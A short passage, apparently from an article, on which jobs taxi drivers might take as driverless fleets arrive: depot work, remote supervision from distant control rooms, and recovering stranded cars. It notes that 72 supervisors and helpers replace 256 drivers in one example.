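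Some drivers could move into new jobs charging and cleaning the cars at depots, or supervising them from control rooms. Supervisors will have to calm passengers and recognise dangerous situations. Experienced taxi drivers should be good at this, and it might suit those who can no longer drive all night. But the supervisors may not work in the same city as the cars, since staff in Yokohama are already due to monitor Nissan's vans in Kobe. The people who recover stranded cars will have to stay nearby. In the example, 72 supervisors and helpers replace 256 drivers, so most drivers displaced by a driverless fleet would have to find work elsewhere.
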